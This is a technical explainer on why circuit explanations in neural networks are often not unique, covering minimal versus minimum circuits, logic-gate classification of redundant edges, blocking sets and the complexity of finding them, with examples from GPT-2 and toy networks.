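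For Méloux and colleagues, an explanation consists of a circuit and an account of what its parts compute. They assigned a logic gate, such as AND or OR, to each neuron and checked that the activations always agreed with the gates. On average, each circuit had about 536 valid interpretations.

Part of this ambiguity comes from choosing which activations count as 1. Suppose a neuron outputs A + B, where A and B are each 0 or 1. If outputs above 0.5 count as 1, the neuron computes OR, but if only outputs above 1.5 count, it computes AND. In one trained network, the same neuron could be interpreted as computing NAND (not AND) with the boundary at −0.003 and NOR (not OR) with the boundary at 0.321.

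Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. They replaced the value of an intermediate step in the algorithm with its value on a different input, did the same to the matching neurons, and compared the two outputs. They tested only two candidate algorithms for exclusive or, but found 159 perfect matches. As the networks got larger, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number.

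The count of 85 includes every working circuit, even those that contain a smaller one. In the six-node exclusive-or network, 16 circuits are faithful but only five are minimal, so requiring minimality would probably remove many of the 85 too. Méloux and colleagues still conclude that preferring sparse circuits cannot identify a single explanation. One of the 12 sparsest circuits in another exclusive-or network had 24 valid interpretations. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* gives a more general reason, which is that the same circuit has different interpretations depending on the chosen level of abstraction.

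Training a network to be sparse doesn't do much to make its circuit unique either. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* (ICLR 2026) varied how small networks learned Boolean tasks. Methods that encourage sparsity, such as a penalty on the size of the weights, correlated only weakly with having a unique circuit. Larger hidden layers led to significantly more equivalent circuits, and simpler tasks led to more redundant ones. Redundant circuits may arise in capacity that the task does not need, which would explain both papers' results, but neither experiment proves this.

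### Why minimality cannot choose between copies

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proves that requiring minimality does not always leave a single circuit, using a network with two hidden nodes, A and B. Both nodes copy an input X that is 0 or 1, and the output is A OR B. With zero ablation, {A}, {B} and {A, B} are all faithful, but only {A} and {B} are minimal, and both are also minimum. Swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged, so any rule that treats the two nodes alike must rate {A} and {B} equally. Choosing between them requires an arbitrary rule, such as alphabetical order.

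We can separate the candidates by also requiring the circuit to predict the network's output when someone sets A or B to 1. Setting A to 1 makes the network output 1 whatever X is. The circuit {B} doesn't contain A, so it still outputs X, which is wrong when X is 0. The circuit {A} fails in the same way when someone sets B to 1. Only {A, B} passes, which makes it the unique minimum circuit under the new test. We can therefore still prefer small circuits, as long as the test includes interventions.

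*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two reasons why several explanations may fit. In underspecification, the evidence is too weak to rule out wrong explanations, and restricting the candidates, for example to minimal ones, can help. In overdetermination, the network has several mechanisms that are each sufficient, and the remedy is to test the explanations on more interventions. Each added test can rule out explanations but cannot add new ones. In a large network, however, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the candidates. The paper recommends reporting all the equivalent circuits, instead of picking one, until someone finds those interventions.

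### Alternative circuits in language models

Language models can have very different circuits for the same task. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* describes a search that finds one circuit and then looks for another, with a penalty for reusing edges. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2, the search found circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges that share only 96. Both ranked the right name above the wrong one on every prompt. The paper calls the overlap close to chance, but it is roughly twice what two random sets of these sizes would share (about 46 edges).

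This pair alone does not prove that the model has two minimal circuits. Nobody has shown that either circuit is minimal, and the 96 edges they share could contain a small faithful circuit that explains why both are faithful. The test is also lenient, because a circuit only has to score the right name above one wrong name.

A three-edge circuit from the same study is stronger evidence. For each of its edges, the researchers found another good circuit without that edge. If all these circuits pass the same test, the minimal circuits for the task have no edge in common. Every faithful circuit contains a minimal one, so an edge shared by all the minimal circuits would be in every faithful circuit, including the three-edge one. But each of those three edges is missing from some other faithful circuit.

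*All Circuits Lead to Rome* argues that these circuits are alternatives that coexist in normal operation, rather than backups that start working only when other parts fail. Its main test cannot establish this, because the researchers set about 96% of the model's edges to zero to run either of the two large circuits, and a backup that takes over under those conditions would also pass. Evidence from the intact model would be more convincing. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites one example, in which several pathways in Llama-2 7B write the answer at the same time while the model reasons step by step.

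Redundancy also varies between prompts. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) finds that alternative sets of neurons are common when a model's confidence in its answer is low and less common when it is high. Two circuits with different edges may still perform the same computation. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) cites earlier work in which structurally distinct circuits did so, but the circuits it obtained by varying seven choices in the analysis were not functionally interchangeable.

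### AND, OR and ADDER gates

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains this redundancy by treating the places where edges from several sender nodes meet at one receiver as logic gates. In an AND gate, the receiver needs all the senders; in an OR gate, any one is enough; and in an ADDER gate, each contributes separately.

Researchers can look for these edges by noising, which corrupts an edge in a normal run to see whether the output changes, or by denoising, which restores an edge in a corrupted run. The table shows the receiver's output for two senders that each send 1 normally and 0 when corrupted.

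| Gate | Receiver's output | Corrupt one edge (noising) | Restore one edge (denoising) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | max(0, sum − 1) | 1 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| OR | 1 − max(0, 1 − sum) | 1 → 1 | 0 → 1 |
| ADDER | sum | 2 → 1 | 0 → 1 |

Noising therefore detects AND and ADDER edges, and denoising detects OR and ADDER edges. Chen and colleagues compare the results of both. If only noising finds an edge, it belongs to an AND gate; if only denoising finds it, an OR gate; and if both find it, an ADDER gate.

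Most circuit searches use noising. If such a search deletes edges one at a time, it can remove one branch of an OR gate without any loss, but must then keep the other. A minimal circuit therefore contains only one of two interchangeable branches. Which branch stays depends on the order of deletion in ACDC and on the starting values in a learned mask.

According to Chen and colleagues, the smallest set of edges with full faithfulness contains every AND edge, every ADDER edge and any one edge from each OR gate. That set is minimal for the gates they describe, but it may not be minimum, because one branch of an OR gate may depend on more components than another, as in *a* OR (*b*₁ AND *b*₂). The classification also mislabels cancelling pairs, such as the constants +1 and −1, as ADDER edges, because changing either one alone changes the output.

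In GPT-2 small, the gates mostly behaved as predicted. On the indirect-object task, removing one edge of an AND gate did about as much damage as removing two, while removing one edge of an OR gate did little. Removing two edges of an ADDER gate did much more damage than removing one. The OR gates almost always combined heads with the same function, such as several heads that detect a repeated name, while the AND gates usually combined heads with different functions. ADDER gates contributed the most to the output.

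Chen and colleagues then built circuits by combining noising and denoising, and compared them with noising-only circuits of the same size on three tasks. Deleting a combined circuit from the model did more damage, as one would expect if it included more of the backup branches. The combined circuits also varied less between random seeds. On the indirect-object task, pairs of 1,000-edge circuits differed on average by about 22 fewer edges with ACDC and 90 fewer with learned masks. These figures measure the reduction in variation, not how much remained.

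Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit is mainly theoretical, because the combined circuits were about as faithful as the noising-only ones. Their labels also depend on how many edges each method selects. If noising selects many more edges than denoising, some ADDER edges will be mislabelled as AND edges. They therefore select the same number of edges with each method, which reduces the problem but does not guarantee that every label is right.

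### Four things a researcher could report

The ten-neuron example and the network a OR (b₁ AND b₂) show how much the possible reports differ. The table leaves out the second network's output neuron, which every circuit keeps.

| Report | Question it answers | Ten-neuron example | a OR (b₁ AND b₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any minimal circuit | What is enough? | One of four circuits, with eight or nine neurons | {a} or {b₁, b₂} |
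| A minimum circuit | What is the shortest description? | The triangle circuit, with eight neurons | {a} |
| Components common to all minimal circuits | What is indispensable? | Input, output and vertex neurons 1, 2 and 3 | None |
| Union of all minimal circuits | What can take part? | All ten neurons | a, b₁ and b₂ |

The components common to all minimal circuits need not form a working circuit. In the ten-neuron example, the five common neurons include no edge neurons, so they output 0 when the network outputs 1. In a OR (b₁ AND b₂), the minimal circuits have no components in common, which means that the network still works when any single component is removed, not that no component matters.

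Under a monotone test, finding a minimal circuit takes at most one test per component, as does finding the components that all minimal circuits share, but finding a minimum circuit is NP-hard.

The union is harder to establish than the common components, because a component may matter only after others are removed. Suppose the network passes without some set K but fails without both K and a component v. If the test is monotone, v must belong to a minimal circuit. The network without K contains a minimal circuit, and if that circuit lacked v, the network would still pass after losing v. In the ten-neuron example, removing K = {edge neuron 12} leaves three active edge neurons. Removing vertex neuron 4 as well switches off edge neuron 34 and the network fails, so vertex neuron 4 is in the union.

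This resembles the minimality criterion that Wang and colleagues used for the indirect-object circuit, but it also requires that the network still pass without K. Failing to find a suitable K doesn't prove that none exists.

Running greedy deletion in several random orders gives an estimate of the intersection and union of all minimal circuits with little computation. If the test is monotone, every component common to all minimal circuits will appear in every result, and every component in any result belongs to the union. In the network with ten modules that each compute a OR (b₁ AND b₂), ten random passes have about an 84% chance of finding both alternatives in every module. Together, those results would contain the entire union and show that the minimal circuits share no components except any fixed output neurons.

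Without monotonicity, the union can include components that contribute nothing in the intact network. The six-node exclusive-or network has the minimal circuit {v₂, v₄}, but in the intact network v₃ cancels v₂ and v₅ cancels v₄. Those four nodes can produce the output in a suitably ablated network, but this does not mean that they produce it in normal operation.

### Two meanings of "necessary circuit"

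Adolfi and colleagues use "necessary circuit" in two ways. In a figure that compares types of circuit, they define it as the units that all minimal sufficient circuits share. In the computational problem they analyse, it is a blocking set of at most k neurons, meaning a set that shares at least one neuron with every sufficient circuit.

If we ignore the output neuron, a OR (b₁ AND b₂) has an empty necessary circuit in the first sense. In the second sense, {a, b₁} is a necessary circuit, even though neither component is indispensable by itself.

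The blocking-set problem is trivial unless researchers exclude the neurons that every circuit keeps by definition, because otherwise the output neuron alone would always be a solution.

The definitions suit different purposes. Researchers can use the common components to identify the parts the network can never do without, and a blocking set to switch the behaviour off even if the network has backups. Adolfi and colleagues prove that finding a blocking set of at most a given size is NP-hard, and that none of the kinds of approximation they studied can avoid this. The result does not apply to the common components, which are easy to find under a monotone test.

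They also define circuit robustness, a related measure of whether the network keeps its behaviour when it loses any k neurons from a chosen set H. Checking this on a single input is coNP-complete, but manageable if H is small. For ten suspected backup heads, a researcher would need to test at most 1,024 combinations.

### Should researchers prefer the smallest circuit?

The obvious reason to prefer a minimum circuit is that having fewer components usually makes it easier to understand. Two circuits with 10 and 20 heads may pass the same test and both be minimal, but a researcher who has to work out what each head does would rather start with the smaller one.

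The minimum also makes networks easier to compare, because even if a network has several minimum circuits, they all have the same size. In the ten-module network, minimal circuits range from 10 to 20 components, so two researchers could correctly report sizes that differ by a factor of two. For large models, the exact minimum usually can't be computed, so a fair comparison would need upper and lower bounds on it.

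However, the smallest circuit may leave out backups. Someone who sees only {a} in a OR (b₁ AND b₂) might expect that disabling a will stop the behaviour, but b₁ and b₂ will keep it going. Choosing the larger minimal circuit, {b₁, b₂}, would not solve the problem, because it leaves out a. A better solution is to report a blocking set or the union of the minimal circuits alongside the smallest circuit.

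A circuit's size also depends on whether researchers count heads, neurons or edges. This affects any comparison by size, so it is a reason to count the same kind of component throughout, but it doesn't justify preferring larger circuits.

A more serious concern is that searching for the smallest circuit can favour one that matches the network's output by coincidence. Suppose a network sums five components, three that each output x and two that output the constants 3 and −3. The constants cancel, so the network outputs 3x. If researchers test only x = 1 and use zero ablation, the component that outputs 3 is a faithful circuit by itself. It is also the minimum circuit, although it has nothing to do with how the network responds to x.

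Testing x = 2 as well exposes the mistake, because the network outputs 6 and the constant still gives 3. The three components that each output x then form the only minimal circuit. Testing more inputs can rule out an accidental match, but it cannot distinguish between two real copies that agree on every input.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns that the chance of finding a spurious explanation grows with the number and complexity of the explanations considered, and it cites work that found circuits even in networks with random weights. Researchers who select the smallest circuit on one set of prompts should therefore test it on new prompts, and preferably with another kind of ablation, because the choice of ablation can change the result. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, zero ablation and resampling gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons.

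*All Circuits Lead to Rome* also criticises benchmarks that reward small circuits, arguing that this assumes further compression will lead to a unique core. But rewarding small circuits doesn't require that assumption, just as we can look for the shortest route between two towns while accepting that several routes may be equally short. The criticism is justified when a researcher finds one small circuit and then describes it as the mechanism behind the behaviour.

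Méloux and colleagues discuss whether explanations must be unique. On a pragmatic view, an explanation only has to predict the network's behaviour or help someone control it, and several explanations may do this equally well. Researchers who want a unique explanation can instead impose stricter causal tests or require several kinds of evidence to agree. Those who take the pragmatic view must still specify what they want to predict. For example, in the network that computes A OR B, the circuit {A} correctly predicts every output of the intact network but wrongly predicts that the output will always be 0 once A is ablated.
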